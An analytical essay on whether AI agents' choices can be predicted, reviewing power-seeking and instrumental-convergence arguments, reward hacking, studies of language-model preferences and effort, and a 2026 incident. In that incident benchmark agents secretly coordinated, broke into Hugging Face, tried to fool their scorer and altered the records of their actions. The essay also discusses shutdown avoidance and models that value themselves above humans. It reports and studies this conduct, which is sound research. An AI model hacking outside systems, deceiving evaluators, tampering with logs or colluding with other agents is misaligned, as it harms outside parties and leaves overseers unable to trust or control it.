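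The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in a comment that Yampolskiy quotes, suggested that we might predict a great deal about a world run by superintelligences by working out what their creators will value. Such systems would be powerful enough to arrange the world to suit their values, and their creators might be able to choose those values. But we would have to know the values fairly precisely. Yampolskiy gives "make the world better" as an example of a goal known only in abstract terms. People who disagree about which worlds are better could not agree on a value of ε for it.

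## Do agents with different goals make the same choices?

Someone packing for a trip abroad will look for her passport. An observer can predict this without knowing her destination, because she needs a passport for nearly all of them. Instrumental convergence is the idea that some means are useful for so many goals that an agent which chooses well will probably pursue them, whatever it wants. If this is right, an observer can predict some of an agent's choices while knowing hardly anything about its value function.

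In 2008 the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro argued that we should expect an advanced AI system to try to survive, keep its goals, improve itself and acquire resources. Nick Bostrom published a similar list in 2012 and combined it with the orthogonality thesis, which holds that an agent of almost any intelligence could have almost any final goal (one it values for its own sake). A system whose only goal was to calculate the digits of pi would still have a reason to acquire computers and to stop people switching it off. Bostrom later concluded that catastrophe is the default outcome of creating a machine superintelligence.

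In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow separates two claims in Bostrom's thesis. The first is that having certain things, such as wealth, would help an agent achieve most goals it might have. The second is that the agent is likely to pursue those things. Gallow says that being a billionaire might help him with his aims, but he is not at all likely to try to become one, because he values the time it would take more than the money. Only the second claim predicts what an agent will choose, and whether it holds depends on what else the agent could do and what it would have to give up.

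### Three chances in four

Suppose an agent can turn left or right. Turning left takes it down a passage to outcome a. Turning right takes it to a junction, from which it can go on to b, c or d. The agent cares only about where it ends up. An observer who knows nothing about its tastes treats the four values as independent draws from one continuous distribution, so ties have probability zero and each outcome is equally likely to be the best. Turning right is optimal whenever the best outcome is b, c or d:

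P(right is optimal) = P(the largest of v(b), v(c) and v(d) exceeds v(a)) = 3/4.

With n outcomes beyond the junction, the probability is n/(n + 1), so it is 99% when n is 99. As before, the probability that the agent chooses an option equals the probability that the option is best, but here the observer is uncertain about the agent's values rather than about the state of the world.

The values don't have to be independent, but the observer must consider every rearrangement of them equally likely. We can assign any four different numbers to the outcomes in 24 ways. The highest number falls on a in six of them and on another outcome in eighteen, so three quarters of the rearrangements favour turning right, whatever the numbers are.

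The agent must also be patient. If the passage and the junction had values of their own, drawn in the same way, an agent that cared only about its next step would be equally likely to turn left or right.

### What the theorem proves

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) extends this kind of counting to Markov decision processes, the standard setting for reinforcement learning. These have a finite number of states, and in each one the agent picks an action. The next state depends on that action and perhaps on chance. Each state carries a reward, and later rewards count for less.

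For each action, we can list the policies the agent could follow afterwards and how often each would visit every state. The list for turning right contains a copy of the list for turning left if swapping the labels of some pairs of states turns every entry on the left list into an entry on the right list. In the example, we swap the passage with the junction and a with b. "Go down the passage and stay at a" then becomes "go to the junction and stay at b", which the agent can do after turning right.

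If this condition holds, and the agent can reach the states on each side only by turning that way, then turning right "tends to be optimal". This means that for any reward function, at least as many of its rearrangements favour turning right as favour turning left. This follows because the same swap of labels turns every rearrangement that favours left into one that favours right, and no two rearrangements become the same one.

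"Tends" means only that the right does at least as well as the left in this count. The theorem alone doesn't give the figure of 3/4, which depends on the details of the example.

A second theorem concerns agents that maximise their long-run average reward, for which states they only pass through don't matter. We can represent shutdown as a state that the agent never leaves. The theorem implies that if the agent could settle in several other states instead, most rearrangements make one of those better than shutdown. In the video game Pac-Man, a player caught by a ghost is stuck on the final screen, while a player who escapes can still reach thousands of other situations. Most reward functions therefore make it optimal to avoid dying immediately, although few of them resemble the game's score.

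Turner and colleagues define the power of a state, roughly, as how well an agent starting there could do, averaged over all the reward functions it might have. Optimal agents do not always choose the move that gives them more power. In one example, with rewards drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, one move leads to a state with power 3/4 and another to a state with power 2/3, but the first move has only a one in three chance of being optimal.

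For example, suppose a main road leads to three towns and a short cut leads to two of them. The best of three random values between 0 and 1 averages 3/4 and the best of two averages 2/3, so the main road gives a traveller more power. But two times out of three, her favourite town is also on the short cut, and she takes that instead.

### Agents that do not optimise

Learned policies are rarely optimal, as Turner and colleagues acknowledge. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), Turner and Prasad Tadepalli replace optimality with a weaker condition, retargetability. A procedure that makes a choice based on a setting, such as a goal, is retargetable if changing the setting can move its choice from a smaller set of outcomes to a larger one.

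One of their examples is a procedure that takes a number from 1 to 6 and chooses A if the number is 1 and B otherwise. It does not maximise anything, but it chooses B for five of the six numbers. The result does not apply to a "stubborn" procedure that always chooses A, because it is not retargetable.

The agent at the junction could therefore make many mistakes and still be more likely to turn right. If it made its best move 60% of the time and otherwise tossed a coin, it would turn right with probability 0.6 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.65. The observer can weaken the optimality assumption but still has to assume something about which settings are likely. Both sides in a forum exchange involving Elstner accept that the theorems describe selection from a whole collection of agents, which is weaker than showing that a particular agent will probably seek power.

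### From most goals to this agent

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that we can learn little about what an agent will do by counting rearrangements. He imagines that he could help an old lady across the street, rob her, blackmail her or murder her, and that he values these outcomes at 1, −100, −150 and −500. Three quarters of the rearrangements of these values favour some crime, just as three quarters favoured turning right. But this does not make him likely to commit one, because his upbringing did not assign the values at random. Thorstad thinks that training will similarly make some goals much more likely than others.

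Turner and colleagues partly anticipated this. They write that some rearrangements may be more likely than others in practice, since designers usually try to specify a good reward function. But they add that it may be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking. Turner later raised another doubt about applying such results, arguing that a trained system need not pursue the reward used to train it.

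Defenders of the prediction can reply that training settles only some of an agent's values. Suppose the values in the example lie between 0 and 1, and training has fixed the value of a at 0.9 but left the other three uniformly random. The probability that turning right is better falls from 75% to 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%. With 99 outcomes beyond the junction instead of three, the probability would be over 99.99%, so even an agent trained to like a would almost certainly turn right.

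Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár gave a formal argument of this kind in 2023. They assumed that a trained agent has one of the goals consistent with its training rewards. They then showed that, under some simplifying assumptions, the agent is likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation.

The calculation with 99 outcomes depends heavily on their values being independent. If an agent has learned that robbery is bad, it has probably also learned something about blackmail, so adding crimes to the list gives it few new chances to find one it likes. Thorstad expects capable systems to generalise in this way. He reports asking the language model GPT-4o whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up research if its sole aim were to cure cancer quickly. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This is good evidence that the model can recognise the plan as wrong, but weaker evidence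 about what a system acting on its own would do.

### How many outcomes are there?

Suppose we describe outcome a as four outcomes that differ only in the colour of a door. If we treat all seven outcomes as equally likely to be the best, the probability of turning right falls from 3/4 to 3/7. But if the agent doesn't care about the colour, the probability is still 3/4. To count correctly, the observer must know which differences matter to the agent, and the argument was supposed to work without this kind of knowledge.

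Thorstad uses this problem against the theorem about shutdown. He replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states in which the agent might count sheep. The agent can move freely within Dreamland but can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent could do elsewhere, so the theorem implies that entering it tends to be optimal. Thorstad says that if we accept this, we can make agents safe by telling them about Dreamland. If we object that a sensible agent would see all of Dreamland's states as much the same, we can no longer argue that agents will avoid shutdown just because it is a single state.

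A plausible answer is that the goals people worry about concern the outside world, where an agent could bring about many things that matter to it, and that few of these goals favour one way of counting sheep over another. But this is an assumption about what agents want, and it would have to come from knowledge of how people build and train them.

### How strong is the bias?

Gallow grants for the sake of argument that a superintelligent agent's desires are random. He assumes that no outcome is more likely than another to satisfy them, that each value is as likely to fall a given distance above the average as below it, and that learning the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the others. He then proves that in a single choice between two options, each is equally likely to be the better one. The agent at the junction favours the right only because going right lets it choose again.

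Gallow finds three biases. The first is towards options that leave less to chance, if the values the agent assigns to outcomes follow a normal distribution. Suppose an agent can have one outcome for certain or take either of two gambles, each an even chance between two further outcomes. A gamble's value is the average of two random values, so it tends to be less extreme than the value of a single outcome. The certain outcome is therefore more often the best of the three options, and also more often the worst. It is the best about 37% of the time, compared with 32% for each gamble.

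The second bias is towards keeping one's desires. Suppose an agent will later choose between a and b, and could now adopt new desires that would make it choose a. Changing its desires leads to one outcome, "changed, with a", while keeping them leaves it a choice between "unchanged, with a" and "unchanged, with b". If the values of these three outcomes are drawn independently from the same distribution, keeping its desires is better two times out of three. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* argues that rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals, because changing a goal is not itself a failure to take the means to a goal the agent has. Gallow avoids this objection by stipulating that the agent judges its options by its present desires.

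The third bias is towards options that allow more choices later. Gallow shows that this is different from trying to survive. Suppose an agent can either play Russian roulette, with a one in six chance of dying, or stop and certainly survive. If it plays and survives, it faces the same choice again. Only one plan stops immediately, while many begin by playing, so an agent with random desires that commits to a plan will probably play.

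Gallow doubts that these biases make human extinction likely. People might threaten a superintelligent agent's plans, but a world with other deliberating agents may also give the superintelligent agent more choices to make. He adds that a bias can make an outcome more likely without making it likely. For example, someone asked to pick a number up to a billion is more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but is very unlikely to say either.

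The argument for catastrophe also depends on the agent pursuing power to an extreme degree. Thorstad has many uses for money but would not rob a bank, even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne point out that a state may seek power without destroying its competitors, perhaps because it gives some weight to the welfare of their citizens.

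### When power does predict a choice

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends part of the idea. He treats power as the range of probability distributions over outcomes that an agent can bring about. If one option allows everything another allows and more, an agent with random goals is more likely to choose it. Survival is an example, if we assume that a living agent could always bring about the same outcomes as if it were dead by doing nothing. If the extra possibilities extend the range in every direction, any agent that isn't indifferent between all outcomes will choose the more powerful option.

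Real choices usually open some possibilities and close others. Tarsney proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of options and still predict which one an agent with unknown goals is more likely to choose. Suppose there are four outcomes and two kinds of power. With the first, the agent can rule out one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. With the second, it can give one outcome a probability of 1/2, leaving 1/6 for each of the others. The table shows the expected values for two kinds of agent.

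| | Rule out one outcome | Favour one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please: three outcomes are worth 1 and one is worth 0 | 1 | 5/6 |
| Hard to please: one outcome is worth 1 and three are worth 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

An observer who doesn't know which kind of agent is more common can't say which power a given agent will probably choose, even if every rearrangement of that agent's values is equally likely.

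Tarsney thinks the prediction is more useful when an agent has a good chance of absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome for certain. No agent that maximises expected value could do better, whatever its goals. Suppose the four outcomes are worth 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 to an agent, and all are equally likely if it does nothing. It can expect 0.5 by doing nothing and 0.8 with absolute power. If a failed attempt would leave it with the worst outcome, trying is worthwhile as long as the chance of failure is below one half. If it could already expect 0.75 by doing nothing, that threshold would fall to about 8%. Tarsney adds that power may be little help in predicting choices in a world like ours, where even the strongest agents cannot hope for anything close to absolute power. He also leaves open whether real AI systems will have anything like random goals.

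An agent can gain power without anyone else losing it. Tarsney describes friends ordering a pizza who are so deferential that each would accept any topping another suggested, so each has absolute power over the pizza. But if they want different toppings and won't defer, one can be sure of getting her way only if the others can't stop her. Turner and colleagues conjecture that optimal agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others, but say they do not yet formally understand when seeking power leads an agent to disempower others.

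## How well does treating an AI system as an optimiser predict what it does?

The power-seeking theorems are attempts to predict a system's choices from hardly any knowledge of its goal. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) instead assume that an observer knows what a system is trying to maximise and has watched it at work in one environment. They ask what the observer can then predict about its choices in another.

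### What the observer can rule out

Bellot and colleagues assume that the system has an internal model of the world and chooses whatever has the highest expected utility according to that model. The observer can measure this utility, which lies between 0 and 1. They also assume that the system is grounded, meaning its model gives the correct probabilities for the results of every option in its training environment. The system only has to behave as if it had such a model, so engineers need not be able to find one inside it.

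The observer needs data on the results of every option, including those the system ranks as inferior. A system that had always chosen optimally would not provide this data, so the observer must also have seen it choose inferior options.

A system is weakly predictable in a new situation if the observer can rule out at least one option because some other option is better under every internal model that fits the data. It is strongly predictable if the observer can rule out all but one option. When there are only two options, the two definitions are equivalent.

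### Two models of the same patients

In the main example, a medical AI system chooses between two treatments, A and B. Each patient's blood pressure is at one of two levels, higher or lower, and there are five equally common kinds of patient. Nobody can tell the kinds apart, but the observer and the system both know how often each treatment works at each level.

Doctors now want to use the system for patients who also take a second drug, which fixes everyone's blood pressure at the upper level. The last two columns of this table show what two models predict for these patients.

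| Kind of patient | Natural blood pressure | Cured in training by | Cured at the upper level by: model 1 | Cured at the upper level by: model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | upper | B | B | B |
| 2 | lower | B | neither | A |
| 3 | lower | A | B | A |
| 4 | upper | both | both | both |
| 5 | lower | neither | B | A |

Both models fit the training data perfectly, because they disagree only about patients whose blood pressure the drug has changed, and the training data include no such patients. But among patients who take the drug, B cures 80% and A cures 20% under model 1, while A cures 80% and B cures 40% under model 2. An observer who doesn't know which model the system has learned can't predict which treatment it will choose.

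The data still limit how far apart the treatments can be. Of every five patients, two naturally have high blood pressure, and the drug changes nothing for them. B cures both and A cures one, so B cures at least 40% of all patients and A at least 20%. Either treatment could cure all of the other 60% or none of them. B's success rate therefore lies between 0.4 and 1, and A's between 0.2 and 0.8. At worst, B's advantage over A is 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4, and A's advantage over B is 0.2 − 1 = −0.8. These are the two bounds Bellot and colleagues report.

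To rule out A, the observer would need B's worst possible advantage to be above zero. Without any data, it would be −1, so the data have helped, but not enough. They would be enough if more patients had been at the upper level to begin with. If B still cured all of those patients and A half of them, and they made up a proportion q of the total, B's worst advantage would be

q − (0.5q + 1 − q) = 1.5q − 1,

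which is positive when q is above two thirds. The prediction is therefore safest when the new situation resembles most of what the system has already met. Training in several environments also helps. If the system had treated some patients whose blood pressure doctors had fixed at the upper level, the observer could simply look up which treatment worked better.

An observer learns even less about some of the system's other beliefs. Bellot and colleagues prove that no behaviour can show that the system believes a patient would have done better or worse as a member of another social group. An observer can learn slightly more about the system's beliefs about harm. If we say that B harms a patient when A would have cured him and B does not, the training data allow the system to believe that B harms between 0% and 40% of patients.

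### Weaker assumptions

Real systems will not satisfy these assumptions exactly, so Bellot and colleagues relax them one at a time. The table shows the worst possible advantage of each treatment in the medical example.

| What the observer assumes | B over A | A over B |
|---|---|---|
| The original assumptions | −0.4 | −0.8 |
| The system's probabilities may be off by up to 0.1 in total | −0.55 | −0.88 |
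| The system pursues something that only resembles the measured utility | −0.64 | −0.82 |
| Blood pressure has changed for unknown reasons, and 90% of new patients are at the upper level | −0.55 | −1 |
| Blood pressure has changed in an unknown way | −1 | −1 |

The second row is an estimate from random sampling. The last row follows from a general theorem that if the system knows something has changed but the observer knows nothing about how, no amount of data lets the observer rule out any option. The fourth row adds the new patients' blood pressure, and its bounds apply to patients at the upper level. The method behind these bounds is cautious, so a system might be predictable even when the method fails to show it.

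Bellot and colleagues also consider a system that detects a difference in utility only when it exceeds some threshold λ. The observer can then rule out an option only if another is better by more than λ under every model, which leaves a wider range of possible choices. Further knowledge of what causes what narrows that range.

In the third row, the system uses its own definition of a healthy patient. When the measured utility counts a patient as healthy, the system's definition does too at least 90% of the time. If the observer can't assume any agreement, both bounds fall to −1. The prediction therefore depends on how closely the system's goal matches the one its developers measured.

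### Whether a system pursues its training reward

It may seem obvious that a system trained to get reward will want reward. Alexander Turner, who worked on the power-seeking theorems, argued against this in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). His argument concerns policy-gradient methods, a common family of training methods in which the system acts and an algorithm then adjusts its parameters θ. In the simplest version, the adjustment after taking action a in state s is

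Δθ = η · R · ∇ log π(a | s),

where R is the reward that followed, π(a | s) is the probability the system gave to the action, and η sets the size of the step. The gradient ∇ gives the direction that would make the action more likely, and the reward determines how far the parameters move in that direction. The system does not have to represent the reward or aim at it for this to work.

Suppose a warehouse robot gets a point whenever a sensor detects a parcel on the right shelf. If shelving a parcel always sets off the sensor in training, and nothing else does, the training algorithm strengthens whatever made the robot shelve parcels. That might be an aim to shelve parcels, an aim to set off the sensor, or a set of habits with no general aim.

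Turner calls an agent a reward optimiser if it gets a lot of reward and reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without reward. For example, a parcel-shelving robot of this kind would rather wave its arm in front of the sensor that triggers its reward than shelve a parcel while the sensor was off. Turner argues that policy-gradient training will not generally produce such agents.

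One reply is that some systems are built to aim at reward, such as a program that predicts the reward of each possible plan and carries out the best one. Turner later said, however, that his essay was about methods without this kind of planning. Another reply is that training still favours whatever gets the most reward. If the robot sometimes waves its arm by accident and gets a point, the algorithm will strengthen that behaviour too. If training covers many situations where doing the intended task doesn't earn the most reward, a system that aimed at the reward would do at least as well as any other.

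Critics also point to reward hacking, in which a system gets reward in a way its developers did not intend. For example, a model may write a program that contains the answers to the tests instead of solving the problem. Turner answers that this is a different phenomenon, since a model can learn an unintended solution without valuing reward for its own sake. A model that values reward and a model that has only learned the trick would both cheat on similar tests. To tell them apart, an observer would have to see them in a case where the trick no longer brought reward.

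Knowing the reward helps most to predict an AI system's actions in situations like those in training, where the algorithm has already strengthened whatever got reward. The reward is least useful for prediction when two goals that training rewarded equally require different actions.

### Do language models have stable preferences?

We can predict a system's choices from its goal only if the goal stays the same from one choice to the next. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested for this consistency in 23 language models, 18 of them open-source. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world, such as the model receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. They then repeatedly showed each model two of these descriptions and asked which it would prefer. The model had to answer "A" or "B".

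Since 500 outcomes make 124,750 pairs, the researchers used a method that selects the most informative pairs to compare. They asked the model about each selected pair several times, in both orders, and recorded how often it chose each outcome.

Researchers first looked for cycles, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x. If a model chose at random within each pair, a quarter of all triples would form a cycle. For the largest models the figure was below 1%, and it generally fell as models became more capable.

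They then fitted a random utility model like Thurstone's, in which each outcome has an average utility μ and a variance σ². The probability of choosing x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This allows some inconsistency but still makes predictions. If all the variances are 1 and the averages of x, y and z are 2, 1 and 0, the model should choose x over y about 76% of the time, y over z equally often, and x over z about 92% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues found that such utilities fitted larger models better. They concluded that value systems have emerged in these models "in a meaningful sense", and reported some disturbing ones, including cases in which a model valued itself above human beings.

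Several features of the design make this conclusion less secure. The models could not answer that they had no preference. A model that always answered "A" would choose each outcome half the time once the two orders were averaged, so the method would record it as indifferent. Averaging is reasonable if the aim is to remove a habit unrelated to values, but anyone predicting the model's next answer needs to know about the habit.

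Sceptics hold that language models merely repeat opinions from their training data. Consistent answers do not refute this, because a model imitating a person with consistent opinions would also be consistent. This may not matter for prediction, as long as the model keeps imitating the same person. The more serious doubt is whether the ranking applies outside the questionnaire. Mazeika and colleagues relied mainly on stated preferences, and a model that consistently says it prefers an outcome may not work towards it when acting as an agent.

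### Do they try as hard as they can?

A system can also have a stable goal and put little effort into it. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, measured how fully a model uses its abilities towards a goal it has been given. Their measure is

GD = (actual result − random result) / (result at full ability − random result).

The score is 1 if the model does as well as its abilities allow and 0 if it does no better than chance. Suppose a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks. Random choices would give a 15 cm tower on average, and the model's skill at measuring would allow 17 cm, but its towers average 16.5 cm. Its score is (16.5 − 15)/(17 − 15) = 0.75. A model that measures badly can still score 1 if it makes the best use of its measurements.

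Everitt and colleagues estimated what a model could do by testing each necessary skill separately, then simulating an agent that used all of them fully. The tasks used three to five simulated blocks, each 5 to 10 cm tall. The models could measure a block any number of times, but each measurement had a typical error of 10%, or 0.8 cm for an 8 cm block. Averaging 16 measurements reduces that error to 0.2 cm.

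Other tasks required dividing the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height. One version replaced a fifth of the model's actions with random ones and sometimes interrupted the model with irrelevant passages from Wikipedia.

Tests in March and April 2025 covered eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, with 30 runs for each combination of task and number of blocks. Most models fell short of full goal-directedness. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, and their shortfall was small enough to be due to chance. The most common failure was taking too few measurements. Most models estimated a block's height fairly well when that was the whole task, but much worse when it was one step in building a tower. Prompts urging the models to try harder helped only a little.

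An observer who assumed that these models did their best would therefore have predicted taller towers than the models built. Someone who saw only the towers might have concluded that the models could not measure. The method depends on a complete list of the skills a task needs. If combining several steps is a separate skill, some of the apparent lack of effort is a lack of ability.

All eight models are now old, and Everitt and colleagues could not test models that reason at length before acting, because those models often made up the environment's replies. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) studies a later agent and also tries to separate ability from aim. The agent behaved much the same when the researchers altered its environment without making the task harder, and when it had to reach an intermediate goal first. But it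 did worse on harder tasks, and things that looked like goals but were irrelevant to the task affected its behaviour. The researchers also tried to read information about the goal from the agent's internal activity, which could provide evidence that its behaviour does not.

### Why agents broke into Hugging Face

The agents OpenAI tested in July 2026 did not lack effort. The company gave tens of thousands of them hacking tasks from a benchmark called ExploitGym. Each agent was supposed to work alone, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of these took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Most were copies of an unreleased research model.

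The most detailed account of the agents' motives is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI, with access to over 70,000 of the agents' messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts. The transcripts included the agents' chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes out as it works.

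The agents might have carried out the attack to find solutions to their tasks, to learn how OpenAI scored them, or to gain control of more computers. They might also have been helping one another or following another agent's instructions. Access to a company's systems is useful for almost any of these goals, so the attack by itself is poor evidence for one over another.

METR had an AI system look for stated reasons in the transcripts of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. Many agents gave more than one.

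| Stated reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| Exploring whatever turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program the agent had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

When the AI system had to pick one main motive for each agent, it chose understanding the scorer for about 60 agents and finding solutions or records for about 30. The agents' circumstances also suggest the first motive. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30 to 40% of its target programs can't be attacked in the required way, and many agents were already confident that their tasks were impossible. Those agents would have had no reason to search for a solution, but they could still have used a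 way to mislead the scorer. The attack also grew out of projects the agents had already started for that purpose.

METR warns that its staff did not check the classifications in detail, and that the two main motives were often hard to tell apart. For example, an agent looking for records of earlier attempts might have wanted either a solution or clues about the scorer. GPT-5.6 Sol did the analysis, and was also the model behind about 5% of the agents involved. It often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it read, and METR could not rule out that it had misled its staff.

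### A wrong belief that looks like a strange goal

The agents' written reasoning especially helped explain why they did not stop sooner. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, reports in a summary published under the same title that the agents had found a way to cheat on every task within four hours. They could skip the task and still produce the code that was supposed to prove success. But they had read the benchmark's paper and believed that the scorer would also check their transcripts and disqualify anyone who had obtained the code improperly. OpenAI had not included such a check, so submitting the codes would have earned them perfect scores.

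An observer who knew how the scoring worked, and assumed that the agents wanted high scores and had correct beliefs, would have expected them to submit the codes and stop. When they carried on for days instead, the observer might have concluded that they wanted something else. In Bellot and colleagues' terms, the agents were not grounded. We can explain their behaviour as a pursuit of high scores only if we know their false beliefs.

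The same belief helps to explain why many agents tried to alter the records of their actions. In the cases METR examined, whenever the agents wrote about why they were altering the records, they wrote about deceiving the automated scorer, although someone who saw only the behaviour might think they were hiding from people. METR found only rare and weak signs that the agents were interested in avoiding human detection, but it may have missed stronger ones.

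All this assumes that the agents' written reasoning is a fair guide to why they acted. They showed no interest in altering it and seem to have assumed that the scorer would not look at it, so they had little reason to disguise it. But honest reasoning can still leave things out, and many agents joined the attack without a clear idea of how it would help them, hoping that something useful would turn up.

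### Their own scores or everyone's

The simplest description is that each agent was maximising its own score, and some of them reasoned as if they were. One planned to tamper with the scoring process. It estimated that tampering would help in fewer than 5% of cases and might ruin its result in more than 20%, and it dropped the plan shortly before submitting.

Other agents gave up their own chances of success to gather information for the rest. One of them still had a very large budget left when others urged it to end its run for an experiment. It agreed, reasoning: "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." It believed the scorer would disqualify it anyway, so it expected to lose little. But an agent that cared only about its own score would have had no reason to accept any loss or spend its remaining effort helping others. METR did not notice agents trying to benefit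 from the others' work without contributing.

This bears on Turner's question but does not settle it. The agents put enormous effort into getting a passing score without doing the task, as a reward optimiser would. However, many of them could not have done the task, so they were not choosing between doing it and getting a passing score. Testing which they prefer would require giving agents tasks they could solve and letting them know that the scorer would mark the honest solution wrong. The original agents' willingness to help one another also suggests that training had given them more than one aim. An OpenAI researcher told the investigators that agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain this willingness.

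After one of the investigators gave a personal view of the incident on the blog Planned Obsolescence, a reader suggested a simpler explanation, that the system was trying very hard to complete its task and that communicating, hiding information and influencing the evaluator were useful ways to do that. This fits most of what the agents did, but it doesn't specify what "the task" was for them. Many recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside the task they had been given, and this rarely stopped them, so they were not pursuing the task if that meant following the instructions. If it meant getting a passing score, the reader's explanation is close to METR's.

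Evidence from training could help decide between these accounts, but METR's investigation did not cover it. The Decoder reports that METR wants future investigations to examine whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour. The agents' later choices might have helped too. An agent optimising only for a passing score should have stopped pursuing Hugging Face once it was clear that nothing there would help, while one optimising for control of more computers should have tried to keep its access. But a large share of the agents, including the main organisers of the attack, stopped running at the same moment early on 12 July, probably because something outside their control shut them down.
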